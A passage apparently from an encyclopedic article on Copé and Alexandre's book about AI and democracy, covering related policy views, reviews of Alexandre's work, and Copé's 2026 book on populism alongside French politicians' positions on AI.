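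Paul Nemitz, a European Commission official, took a position close to Copé's in the same issue of *The Progressive Post* as Alexandre's article. In *L'IA et les GAFAM ne peuvent échapper au contrôle démocratique*, Nemitz (2019) starts from human rights, democracy and the rule of law, the standards for all government action under liberal constitutions, and asks how AI should be designed to strengthen them. Though still an argument about what ought to happen, this is a stronger case for regulation than an appeal to save humanity, because courts already apply those principles.

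Alexandre also wrote that technology and democracy had become contradictory terms for lack of politicians capable of the task. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe is more hopeful. It expects AI, if suitably governed, to help citizens understand complicated policies, deliberate with one another, and find common ground in large groups. *IA générative et démocratie* (Helberger, de Vreese and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Council's democracy committee, covers both the benefits and the risks of generative AI for public debate.

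The *Grand débat* shows what such a benefit might look like. No minister could read two million contributions, and in 2025 the Fondation Jean-Jaurès presented them as a textbook case for a tool that uses small, open-source AI models to map the arguments in large bodies of text. The foundation says the tool introduces no bias, but no method of sorting opinions can promise that, since someone has to decide which opinions count as the same. The analysis also came six years after the protests that prompted the consultation. Still, it is a modest example of the technology serving a democratic purpose. The Parliamentary Assembly's optimism depends on governance being in place, and Alexandre's central argument is that it will not be.

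### Reception

The book itself seems to have attracted little criticism. No substantial review of it has come to light, and The Progressive Post noted that it had not been translated into English. Most mentions of it in print are single lines in biographical notes on Alexandre. The note under his spring article calls it his latest book without mentioning Copé, as does the profile in European Scientist.

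Reviewers paid more attention to *La guerre des intelligences*, Alexandre's broader 2017 book on human and artificial intelligence. A notice in the French medical journal *Hegel*, *La Guerre des Intelligences* (2018), credited him with a solid account of how human intelligence develops, but described his ideas about the future as very personal and based on hypotheses. Agence Europe recommended the book for its questions about the future of society, but found that some of his beliefs bordered on obsession and led him to repeat himself. These criticisms also apply fairly well to the spring 2019 article, which contains a series of sweeping predictions without supporting figures, but they can't be used to judge Copé's half.

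### AI and populism in 2026

Copé's latest book, *Quand les populistes trahissent le peuple* ("When populists betray the people"), is about populism. Plon published it on 9 April 2026, and he was still promoting it on television in November, according to AgoraVox. It is unclear how much it deals with AI. The conservative magazine *Causeur* attacked him over the book. *Why Cope Discredits Himself by Insulting Populists*, a summary of that article on the news aggregator Ground News, reports that he fears artificial intelligence more than the Islamisation of France. He may have written this in the book or said it in an interview.

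The remark calls for some caution because it comes second-hand from a hostile critic who wanted to show that Copé had given up protecting the country. If the report is right, Copé still regards AI as one of the main dangers facing France, but it does not show whether he now accepts Alexandre's theory that AI produces populism. His known explanations of political anger are different, or at least broader. In 2016 he cited digital technology alongside global politics and a French fear of risk, and in his November 2026 interview he blamed Macron's governing from the centre.

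The politicians around Copé no longer treat AI as a specialist subject. In July, Bruno Retailleau, whom Copé backed for the party leadership, published *Sur l'IA, nous avons une fenêtre de tir de deux ans* ("On AI, we have a two-year window") on the party's website. Retailleau (2026) writes that he uses ChatGPT and Claude every day and that he specialised in digital policy as a young senator in the 2000s. On 4 December, five presidential candidates debated AI on BFMTV. Loupia (2026) reports in *Quelle IA souveraine veulent les candidats à la présidentielle ?* that all five wanted France to adopt "sovereign" AI but disagreed about whether to tax the technology and about the European Union's digital rules.
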